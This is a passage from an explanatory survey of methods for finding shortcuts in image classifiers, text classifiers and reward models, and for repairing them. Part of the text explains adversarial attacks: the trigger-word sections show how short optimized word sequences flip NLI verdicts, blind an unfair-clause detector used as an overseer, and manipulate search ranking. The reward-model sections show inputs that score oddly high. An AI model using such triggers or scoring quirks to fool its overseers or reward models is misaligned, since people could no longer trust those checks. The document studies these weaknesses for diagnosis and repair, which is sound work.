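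Such a mixture has two possible explanations. The classifier may rely on all three features, in which case the direction is correct but does not show how much each one matters. Or the classifier may rely only on hair colour, while the generator changes the other features because they usually occur with it, as in the toy overseer's realistic edit. Changing one feature at a time would distinguish between the two.

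The method that Bender and colleagues propose, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), starts with a dictionary of directions in the activations of a pretrained image network. The dictionary may come from labelled examples, from the directions in which the activations vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a picture has activation z and contains an amount c of the feature with direction v, the edited activation is

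z′ = z + (c′ − c) v.

The new amount c′ is the largest or smallest that occurs in a validation set, depending on which way the verdict needs to move. This keeps the feature within its usual range, although the edited picture as a whole may still be unusual. A diffusion model then turns z′ into an image, reusing a code from the original picture to preserve details such as its layout.

To find out which directions a particular classifier relies on, the method fits a linear imitation of it, P(z) = w·z + b, that uses as few dictionary directions as possible. Along v, the imitation changes its verdict after a step of

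δ* = −P(z) / (w·v).

If the permitted step is shorter than this, the method skips that edit. Otherwise it generates the picture and runs the real classifier on it. The edit counts as a verified flip only if the real classifier changes its verdict and a new encoding of the picture shows that the intended feature moved in the requested direction. The method ranks the directions by number of verified flips.

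On the toy overseer, this method gives the right answer if the dictionary contains separate directions for correctness and polish. Moving along the correctness direction never flips the verdict, because w·v = 0. A step just over 1 along the polish direction flips the verdict on an answer at (0, 0). The method tests the two parts of the realistic edit separately.

But the dictionary can undo this advantage. If correctness and polish have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the toy answers vary most along correctness + polish and polish − correctness. Moving along either direction can flip the verdict, but neither isolates polish. Bender and colleagues had a similar problem with synthetic pictures of a square on a plain background. A dictionary built from variance alone separated the square's brightness from the background's, but it mixed horizontal and vertical position.

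### A shortcut in a freight-car classifier

The most interesting test used a classifier that nobody had tampered with. Bender and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell freight cars from passenger cars, using the activations of DINOv3, a large pretrained network. The photographs were from ImageNet, 1,300 per class. Their dictionary was a public SAE with 6,144 features, which other researchers had trained on a different network, OpenAI's CLIP.

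The usual way to explore an SAE is to look at its most active features. Here the most active feature represented trains, which doesn't explain the decision because both classes contain trains. When the features were ranked by verified flips instead, one automatically named "bin" came first. It changed the body of the car, so it was legitimate evidence. "Tracks" came second, with 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti. An earlier study had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

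The generated pictures also showed that the feature's automatic name, "tracks", was too broad. The feature represented a central view down a track receding into the distance, not rails anywhere in the picture. Someone relying on the name might have tested the wrong thing, for example by adding rails beneath a train seen from the side.

However, the edits often rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding tracks to it. Many of the edited pictures contained no car, and the classifier, which has only two labels to choose from, labelled the empty track a freight car. The edit may have flipped the verdict by removing a passenger car's windows rather than by adding the view down the track. The verification cannot rule this out, because it confirms only that one feature moved, not that the others stayed the same. Canby and colleagues measured both in their experiments on BERT, and a similar check would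 be useful here.

To repair the classifier, Bender and colleagues used Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender and other co-authors introduced in 2023. The classifier is the student, and a person or a more reliable model is the teacher. The teacher looks at each picture that flipped the student's verdict and decides whether the correct label has also changed. The method discards the pictures whose correct label has changed and adds the rest to the training data with their original labels. The student then trains again.

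For the toy overseer, a suitable training example would be an incorrect answer with added polish. The teacher would still judge it incorrect, so the overseer would learn that polish is not enough. But if the realistic edit mixes features and also makes the answer correct, the method discards the example, even though polish alone had flipped the verdict.

With DiDAE, all the edits along one direction are supposed to change the same feature, so the teacher can look at a set of before-and-after pairs and judge the direction once instead of judging every picture. For the freight cars, the teacher was the paper's first author.

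After one round of repair, the average accuracy across four groups (freight cars and passenger cars, each with and without the tracks feature) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This removed about a fifth of the remaining error, but the groups with tracks were small. Before the repair, the classifier misjudged only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the one freight car error would raise the average by 0.9 points, which is more than the whole improvement. The experiment gives good reason to suspect a shortcut, but little evidence that it causes many mistakes on ordinary photographs.

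A second experiment gave clearer results. Bender and colleagues removed training photographs of fireboats and lifeboats until water jets appeared only with fireboats. The jet then ranked first among the SAE features. The linear imitation predicted 444 flips for it. Of these, 109 also occurred in the real classifier and 92 passed the full verification. Another feature, named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips but only four verified ones. It would have ranked second without the check on real pictures.

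Repair raised the average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. As expected from the diagnosis, accuracy improved most on pictures without a water jet, rising from 93.4% to 98.1%, compared with a rise from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one. The test was favourable, however, because Bender and colleagues had used the SAE's own water-jet feature to select the training pictures. This guaranteed that the shortcut would match an entry in the SAE's dictionary, whereas an unknown shortcut might not.

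### Are separate directions worth the trouble?

Bender and colleagues compared several methods by how much their pictures helped to repair a classifier. Their measure is the share of the remaining group error that the repair removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before).

This has an advantage over counting flips, because an invisible pattern may flip many classifiers, but training on it should do little to reduce their reliance on the shortcut. On a classifier for blond hair that had learned to use gender, a method with a single direction had a gain of 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points across runs. The strongest gradient search had a gain of 23.4%, and DiDAE 35.5%. DiDAE also produced about 14 pictures a second, while the gradient search took almost a minute for each one. On the synthetic squares, though, the gradient search had the higher gain,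 90.6% against DiDAE's 77.0%.

Two details limit what this comparison shows about finding unknown shortcuts. The single-direction method it tested was related to Sobieski and Biecek's but simpler. DiDAE's dictionary for the portraits came from labels for only two features, blond hair and gender. This made DiDAE very unlikely to miss the shortcut, whereas the other methods had to find it among all the other features of a face.

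Bender and colleagues tried deleting the shortcut's direction from the activations, instead of generating new training pictures, on a linear classifier for blond hair. Deletion achieved a gain of 22.6%, compared with 70.6% for training on the counterfactual pictures. They suggest that the network represents gender along several overlapping directions, so deleting one leaves the others available.

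Separate directions can also come from the image generator itself. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use StyleGAN, a generator in which individual channels often control one visible property. Their method, Detect, first estimates which channels affect the classifier's score most. It then changes those channels one at a time, and a vision-language model judges whether each visible change is relevant to the task. In their example, a glasses classifier's score should fall when the glasses disappear, but it also fell after changes to eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight.

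Chen and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned convolutional classifiers tended to rely on local details, such as other facial features that often occur with the target, while weakly supervised transformers tended to rely on global properties, such as the surroundings. The two groups differ in both training and design, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference. Their definition of a spurious feature is also lenient. It requires only one pair of pictures in which changing an irrelevant feature shifts the score by more than a threshold, which shows that the classifier is sensitive to the feature but not that it relies on it.

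### Repair when data are scarce

The repair experiments so far come from people who developed the method. Delzer and Bender ran a broader comparison, although Bender also helped develop CFKD. They wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are limited and a shortcut may hold almost without exception. For four of their five image datasets, they built training sets of 800 images, with only eight images in each group that broke the pattern. The validation sets had two more from each of these groups.

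Each of these four collections had two versions. In one, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of each class's images. In the other, the shortcut was nearly absent from one class and present in half of the other class's images. The fifth collection, microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut in follicle size, because follicles at a later stage of growth are usually larger. The correct way to judge the stage is by the layers of cells around the follicle.

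The table compares CFKD with four methods that need to know which training pictures contain the shortcut. One retrains the last layer on a balanced subset of the data, and another gives extra weight to whichever group has the largest errors. The other two estimate the shortcut's direction in the activations and either remove it or penalize the classifier for responding to it. The figures are average group accuracy on new pictures, in percent.

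| Task and shortcut | Pattern in | Before repair | Best of the other four | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | Both classes | 51.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| | One class | 68.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling; watermark | Both classes | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| | One class | 59.4 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | Both classes | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| | One class | 76.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
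| Breast cancer in tissue; hospital | Both classes | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| | One class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicle stage; size | Natural | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and second in two. It did particularly well on blond hair, where the shortcut consists of many facial features and the other methods barely helped. But on the second cancer dataset it brought no improvement, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, a decline that the average did not show.

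The other methods had to choose their settings by accuracy in validation groups of only two pictures each, so one lucky verdict could make a poor setting look good. CFKD instead used the share of flips for which the teacher agreed that the correct label had changed. This share should rise as the student stops relying on the shortcut.

In practice, people may not know which pictures contain the shortcut either. Delzer and Bender tried to identify them by grouping heatmaps, the method that helped Lapuschkin and colleagues expose the copyright tag. It worked well for the background of the squares but gave no usable labels in four of the nine cases. On the portraits it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender, and on some of the cancer pictures it picked out a black bar. These may be real shortcuts that arose by chance in a small dataset, but Delzer and Bender were trying to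 repair different ones.

CFKD needs a teacher instead of these labels. In this comparison, the teacher was another classifier, trained on the same task with balanced data without the shortcut. None of the other methods had access to such a model, and anyone who had one could use it in place of the faulty classifier. The results show how much counterfactuals can help when a reliable teacher is available. In a hospital, the teacher would have to be a physician, who would take longer and might disagree with colleagues about some of the generated pictures.

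### Asking dermatologists what changed

Physicians can also help at the earlier stage of naming the features. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023), Alex DeGrave and co-authors examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. A generative model altered pictures of skin until the classifiers gave a different verdict, and dermatologists described the medically meaningful differences.

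Some of the changes affected features that dermatologists would use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others affected undesirable features, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. An engineer might have noticed that the pigment had changed without knowing whether this was medically relevant. But expertise does not solve the problem of mixed features, since a generator may change the surrounding skin merely because it tends to vary with the lesion. Colour balance is the easiest of these features to test separately, because ordinary photo software can shift it without altering the lesion's shape or texture.

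## What do optimized trigger words show about text classifiers?

Naming the feature that a search has found ought to be easier with text than with images, because the search returns words, while a change to an image still has to be described. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence of words that pushes a model to a chosen verdict when added to any text. Such a trigger is the textual counterpart of a global direction. They argued that because it does not depend on any one input, it reveals patterns in the model's general behaviour.

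The search for a trigger t minimizes

average over inputs x of L(f(t followed by x), target verdict),

where L is small when the model f assigns a high probability to the target verdict. The trigger starts as a filler word such as "the". A model represents each word by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so the gradient g of the average loss gives a quick estimate of what would happen if another word's embedding e′ replaced the current one, e:

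change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g.

The search tries the words with the best estimates, keeps whichever works best, and repeats.

### One added word

The clearest results came from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. One of their models responded as follows:

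| Original label | Added word | Verdicts that still match the label | Most common other verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.5% | Neutral, 8.6% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.2% | Contradiction, 99.4% |
| Entailment | sad | 0.5% | Neutral, 94.2% |
| Neutral | None | 79.7% | Entailment, 11.7% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 15.8% | Contradiction, 84.0% |
| Contradiction | None | 84.8% | Neutral, 10.1% |
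| Contradiction | joyously | 70.9% | Neutral, 29.0% |

The search used only this model and one other, but "nobody" cut a third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%.

These figures assume the original label is still correct after the trigger word is added, which is doubtful for some of the words. A reader might take "nobody" in front of a sentence as denying it. Adding "sad" can also change the right answer. A premise about a man playing a guitar supports the hypothesis that a man is playing music, but not that a sad man is, so "neutral" may be correct. The near-zero accuracies therefore overstate how badly the models judge, and comparing the triggers with the training data gives better evidence of a shortcut.

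### The same words in the training data

The crowd workers who wrote the SNLI hypotheses fell into habits. For example, an easy way to contradict a description of people doing something is to write that they are asleep, and three of the ten words listed for contradiction in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) refer to sleeping. According to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), habits like these make it possible to label about two-thirds of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone, when guessing would get about a third. Text written by language models has repeated patterns too, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also do well on pairs that language models wrote.

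The usual measure of such a habit is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when a word occurs with a label more often than chance would predict. Wallace and colleagues ranked all the hypothesis words by PMI and checked where their triggers fell. "Nobody" came first for contradiction, and the other nine contradiction triggers were all above the 97th percentile. Eight of the ten neutral triggers were above the 98th. This is strong agreement, but many words can still rank above a trigger with a high percentile. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, almost 600 would rank above "none", which was at the 97.1st percentile.

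Words with very high PMI for contradiction also worked as triggers. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1% and 4%, nearly as low as "nobody" did. Counting words would therefore have found much the same shortcuts, and adding those words to some test sentences would have confirmed that the model responds to them.

Triggers meant to produce the verdict "entailment" mostly failed, and only half of them had a PMI above the 95th percentile. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models infer entailment when the two sentences share many words. No fixed word can increase the overlap in every pair, so a trigger search would miss this shortcut even if the models relied on it heavily.

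Like the chess notation in the earlier example, "nobody" can flip almost any verdict when added but affect few in normal use, because even the most telling words in SNLI are not very frequent. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) tested an SNLI model by removing single words from ordinary sentences and measuring how well the training data supported each prediction. By this measure, the known giveaway words often mattered most.

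### What does optimization add?

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, compared the two approaches on a classifier that people could use as an overseer. They trained it to flag unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service, and it recognised 80% of the unfair clauses. When they inserted eight words that the training data associated with fair clauses, this fell to about 60%. They could choose these words without access to the classifier. Optimized triggers of the same length reduced it to between 13% and 23%.

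The result depended on the statistic used to choose the words. Eight words with high PMI lowered accuracy only to about 76%. The more effective words came from local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by how often the word and label occur together. Suppose that 90% of clauses are fair. A word that occurs ten times, always in fair clauses, has a PMI of log(1/0.9), or 0.105. A word that occurs 1,000 times, 95% of them in fair clauses, has a PMI of only 0.054, but its local mutual information is about 50 times higher. The first word's association with fair clauses may be a coincidence, while the second word gives the classifier plenty of examples to learn from. The PMI words also serve as a rough control, showing that interrupting a clause with eight words does not by itself lower accuracy much.

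The optimized triggers were full of courtroom vocabulary, such as "witness" and "testimony". Xu and colleagues had started from a language model trained on legal texts, which may be why these words were associated with the verdict "fair". The classifier may instead give that verdict, the label of nine clauses in ten, to anything that does not resemble an unfair clause. Either way, words about testimony probably have little to do with its verdicts on ordinary terms of service. The optimized triggers had a larger effect than the words from the training data, but the latter are better candidates for what the classifier ordinarily relies on.

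Document ranking gives a stronger reason to optimize trigger words. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) studied BERT-based models that score how relevant a document is to a search query. When the researchers searched for words that would raise a document's rank, about half of the results came from the query, as one would hope. But words about natural disasters, religion, ethnicity and medicine also kept appearing, for queries that had little in common. One set of five words, including "earthquakes" and "childbirth", raised documents by 63 places out of 100 on average, according to the survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). Random words moved documents much less.

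These words were rare in the document collection and did not have high mutual information with relevance, so counting words would not have revealed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from BERT's original training, since rankers trained on two different datasets favoured similar topics. They also point out that some of the queries were about diseases or ethnic groups. Deleting the words from documents that contain them would show whether the bias distorts normal search results.

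Optimization also helps when the training data are unavailable, as they often are for a commercial overseer. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) first used optimization to construct artificial inputs that a model confidently assigned to each class, then searched for triggers on those inputs. A single word found this way cut accuracy on SNLI's entailment pairs from about 91% to less than 0.6%, matching the effect of triggers found with real data. Singla and colleagues conclude that one can find the same shortcuts in either the dataset or the model.

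That conclusion holds less well for tasks where single words matter less. On SQuAD, where a model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph, Wallace and colleagues inserted a fixed wrong answer surrounded by other words. Depending on the type of question, optimized surrounding words made the model choose the wrong answer 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 0% to 29% for the best surrounding words built from word statistics. When Wallace and colleagues shortened each question to its first word, such as "who" or "when", triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time. This suggests that the model selects an answer of the expected type and relies too little on the rest of the question.

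### Why triggers are hard to read

For a classifier of film reviews, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. Wallace and colleagues had kept the search from using words that express sentiment, because a word like "awful" is a good reason to judge a review negative.

The objective doesn't reward sense or grammar, so the search accepts any word whose embedding lies far enough in the useful direction. Three words can work together even if each has little effect on the model alone. Word order can also matter. One trigger for "why" questions on SQuAD worked 31.6% of the time as found, but only 1.7% on average after the words around the answer were shuffled. Restarting the search often gave a different trigger that worked about equally well, much as searches from different portraits gave different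 directions for age.

If researchers can't interpret a trigger, they don't know which feature to test. "Fiennes" might flip the verdict because an actor of that name appeared in some badly reviewed films, or because the model represents the rare name similarly to negative words. The flip rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Without a guess about the feature, researchers can't add it by other means, look for it in ordinary reviews, or write training examples that correct the model's reliance on it.

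Limiting the search to whole words removes some of the clutter. For the contract classifier, this weakened the triggers by less than six percentage points. Another possible approach is to look for the readable sentences nearest to a trigger. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the unreadable triggers it studied lay close, in the model's embedding space, to meaningful sentences on the topic they were meant to produce. If this is generally true, the nearby sentences could help explain a trigger, but the explanation would still be a hypothesis.

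### Starting with readable cues

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, reverse the order of work. They begin with cues that people can read and then test whether a classifier uses them:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface cues. It writes each cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. The method then merges duplicates and keeps cues that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back.
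3. A screening step looks at examples where the cue contradicts the correct label, such as a hypothesis that contains "not" but does not contradict the premise. The cue passes if the classifier gives the label associated with the cue more often there than on examples without it.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without seeing the original one.
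5. The method compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after. It counts the cue as verified if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a statistical test rules out chance.

Step 3 sorts examples in the way that would have exposed the toy overseer, except that GPT-4o, rather than a person, has to propose the cue. Step 4 then applies the removal test to texts that already contain the cue.

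The main test used BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, trained on MNLI, a dataset like SNLI with more varied texts. From 5,000 examples, GPT-4o proposed 625 cues, and ten survived step 2. BERT relied on nine of them by this test and RoBERTa on six. The odds ratio in this selection compares the odds of the label with and without the cue:

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Share of the label's examples with the cue | Change for BERT after removal (points) | Verified for |
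|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, only one negative | Contradiction | 8.1 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

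Word overlap, which the trigger search could not reveal, had the largest effect. Ravuru and Srivastava found some independent support for this when they retrained BERT to depend less on the verified cues and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on overlap. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% with the best retraining method, and accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points.

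The experiment leaves open whether BERT relies on the cue in the bottom row of the table. Ravuru and Srivastava take that row as proof that a strong association in the data need not affect the model, but the rejected cue's measured effect was almost the same as negation's. The difference is that negation had 421 usable pairs of texts and this cue had 27. Relative to the variation between pairs, the rejected cue's effect was even slightly larger, at 0.32 standard deviations against 0.28 for negation in the training run they report in detail. About 70 pairs with the same average and spread would have been enough for it to pass.

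Screening removed none of the ten cues for either model, so all the filtering at the model stage came from the rewrites. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted rewrites by hand and found the correct label unchanged in 94, but a rewrite can keep the label and still change other things. Two sentences that share "a", "man" and "is" already share more than two words, so removing the overlap may mean rewriting most of a sentence. Some of the 15-point fall could come from making the entailment harder to recognise. Comparing these rewrites with equally extensive ones that keep the overlap would help, as it did when Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps with paraphrases.

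When a text contains several cues, the rewrites also remove them together, and the method attributes the whole change to each one. A cue can therefore appear to have an effect that came from another cue, as correctness could in the toy overseer's realistic edit. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are upper limits on what each cue contributes. An average fall in probability also does not show how many verdicts flipped.

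They repeated the procedure on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Six of the ten cues contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities. Together, these covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". All ten cues passed the test when GPT-4o removed cues together, but interjections failed for BERT when it removed one cue at a time. Retraining BERT's last layer with the other nine cues raised its accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups.

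Of the ten "shortcuts", the use of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, a 67-point drop in the probability of a toxic verdict. But insults are good evidence of toxicity. The result may mean that BERT overlooks hostile comments without obvious insults, which would be worth fixing, but not by teaching it to ignore insults. The method can measure whether a classifier uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

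The sentiment experiment has the opposite problem. Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 cues on two sets of film reviews, all of them words like "terrible" and "superb", and none had a significant effect. They expected this because such words are part of what the classifier should judge. That makes the words legitimate evidence, but it doesn't explain why removing them had no significant effect. The rewritten review had to remain negative, so it presumably contained other signs of a negative opinion. A classifier that relied entirely on sentiment words could pass this test as long as some were left.

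Simple word counts remained competitive with UNMASK. With one repair method, cues chosen by PMI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 60.5%, against 63.8% for UNMASK's cues. That is about 70% of the improvement UNMASK's cues gave, though Ravuru and Srivastava ran the PMI version only once. On CivilComments, UNMASK's cues were seven points better than PMI's when only the last layer was retrained, but more than three points worse with another repair method. UNMASK's advantage is that its code can express length, overlap and combinations of words across two sentences. It can't express tone, topic or style, which could matter a great deal for a detector of machine-written text.

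## What does searching for extreme scores reveal about reward models?

A single question has few enough possible one-word answers to try them all, whereas a search for trigger words can try only the most promising candidates because testing every combination would take too long. Christian and colleagues asked ten open reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", using every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Six of the models are based on Meta's Llama 3 language models, which have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000.

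A ranking of 128,000 answers contains about eight billion verdicts, one for each pair. This kind of search also can't get stuck at a local maximum, so the top answer it finds is the one-token answer that the model scores highest.

### The best and worst words

Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model there with two billion parameters. All ten gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens much higher ones.

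Two models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different words. The Gemma model ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as your own. The Llama model ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model's lowest scores went to slurs, obscenities and words for violent crimes, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first pattern comes from training to avoid harm and the second from training to be helpful.

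Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, including words that aren't slurs. In the Llama model's ranking, a word for gay people came second to last. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, which would make them a shortcut for predicting rejection. But the words may also score low because a noun for a group of people is a strange answer to this question. The Gemma model gave "pathologist" exactly the same score, −9.25, as a word for Black people. The low scores alone therefore don't show how much the minority group itself affects the score.

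### Reversing the question

Asking for the worst thing ever helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a word's score has a general part g and a part v that changes sign with the question:

score as the best thing = g + v

score as the worst thing = g − v

Half the sum of the two scores gives g, and half the difference gives v. Christian and colleagues found many words that scored badly on both questions and a few that scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder". If a reward model had treated "worst" as simply the opposite of "best", g would have been the same for every word.

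In a further search over two-token answers, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. If the score reflected a judgement that the group is bad, the word should have scored well as the worst thing. The result fits a general penalty on mentioning the group, which could also lower the score of a harmless answer about Jewish history. Christian and colleagues call this linguistic erasure.

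The question's wording also affected which words the models distinguished most sharply. When the question was about the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst, five models showed the reverse. Annotators normally pick the better of two responses, and Christian and colleagues suggest this may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart.

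Frequent English words tended to score higher than rare ones. The association was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more frequent in English, and after adjusting for this, the association was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Much of the apparent preference for common words on the positive questions may therefore be a preference for positive words. The result for "worst" is more convincing, because a preference for negative words would raise the scores of rarer words. Even so, common words differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being shorter. Replacing words in ordinary responses with rarer synonyms would be a better test of whether the models rely on word frequency.

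### Disagreement between models, and with people

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to a similar question.

The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, two reward models agreed on about 77% of pairs (τ = 0.55), while a reward model and the website's visitors agreed on about 64% (τ = 0.29). Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

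People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. People ranked "Black people" around 200th, and the models ranked it 6,591st. This comparison is better evidence of a problem than the one-word scores, because people ranked the same phrase among the same alternatives. But the people who did the ranking were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not.

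Some of the disagreement between reward models comes from the language models that developers started with. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the token search with 54 versions of the question. They used psychologists' lists of words about pursuing individual goals, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". On positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked the individual-goal words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked the relationship words higher. On negative questions, the pattern reversed. The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

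The follow-up also trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. Since only the starting model differed, some of a reward model's preferences do not come from its annotators.

### Do one-word answers matter?

A reward model normally judges whole responses, and most of the tokens in this search would never occur as an answer. The standard theory of training with a reward model gives an idea of which scores matter. If π is the probability of an answer y before training, its probability afterwards is proportional to

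π(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where r is the score and β sets how strongly training follows it. Take β = 1 and an answer with a starting probability of one in a billion. To become as likely as an answer that started near certainty, it would need a score 20.7 points higher. But only 14.8 points separate the best and worst tokens for the Llama model with the code fragments. The exact scores of those fragments therefore make almost no difference to training.

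Differences among plausible answers matter much more. The same model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "love" 2.28, a gap that would nearly triple the odds of "freedom" relative to "love". But "LOVE" in capitals scored 3.25, which removed almost the whole gap, so the gap may not reflect a preference for one value over the other. The model doesn't simply reward capitals, since a capital F slightly lowered the score of "freedom". Averages over many words and questions, as in the follow-up, are much safer evidence than the ranking of any two words.

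Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers by starting with a meaningless string and using gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The two-billion-parameter Gemma model gave "LOVE" a score of about 4.6 alone and 9.0 between pairs of asterisks, which many chatbots use for bold type. Gemma's chat model often starts its answer to this question with the same asterisks, so the reward model may have inherited a tendency to score them highly. Adding and removing bold type in ordinary responses would test this.

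When the question no longer asked for one word, the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical mixtures of enthusiasm, emojis and remarks that the answer is subjective. The lowest-scoring were mostly code. In their follow-up, Christian and colleagues treat these longer answers as preliminary evidence that the one-word findings generalise. The answers show some of the same patterns, but a chatbot would be very unlikely to write them, so they provide little evidence of how the reward model scores ordinary responses.

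### Using a reward model to find its own mistakes

A more useful search would look for fluent responses that the reward model misjudges. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose such a method, called REFORM. They start with a language model that has learned to write responses of the preferred kind. At each step it proposes its five likeliest next tokens, and the method picks the token t that minimizes

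r(x, text so far + t) − α · log π(t),

where x is the prompt, r the reward model's score and π(t) the language model's probability for the token. The first term steers towards a low score, and the second keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens when α is positive.) If the finished response scores below the rejected response to the same prompt, the reward model has probably made a mistake. A second search uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and looks for bad responses with high scores.

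To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang select the 5% of training pairs on which it most strongly prefers the right response. They generate a variant of each response in these pairs and add the variants that flip the verdict to the training data, with the correct preference. This adds at most two variants per pair, which increases the data by at most 10%. They then train a new reward model from scratch.

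They tested the repaired reward models on responses that another language model had altered by adding padding, misspelling or repeating harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. The published version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% for reward models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The repair did not help with every alteration, and robustness to capitals fell slightly.

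Accuracy on unaltered pairs hardly changed:

| Training data | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% |

With 512 test pairs from each dataset, these are net losses of three and about nine correct verdicts, which could easily be due to chance. But training on all the data mattered. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the existing BeaverTails model further on only the corrected failures, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

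The small change in accuracy suggests that the flips exposed a weakness that rarely affects ordinary verdicts. But the new model could instead have replaced one shortcut with another that works equally well, or corrected some verdicts and got others newly wrong. Comparing the two models' verdicts pair by pair would help distinguish these explanations.

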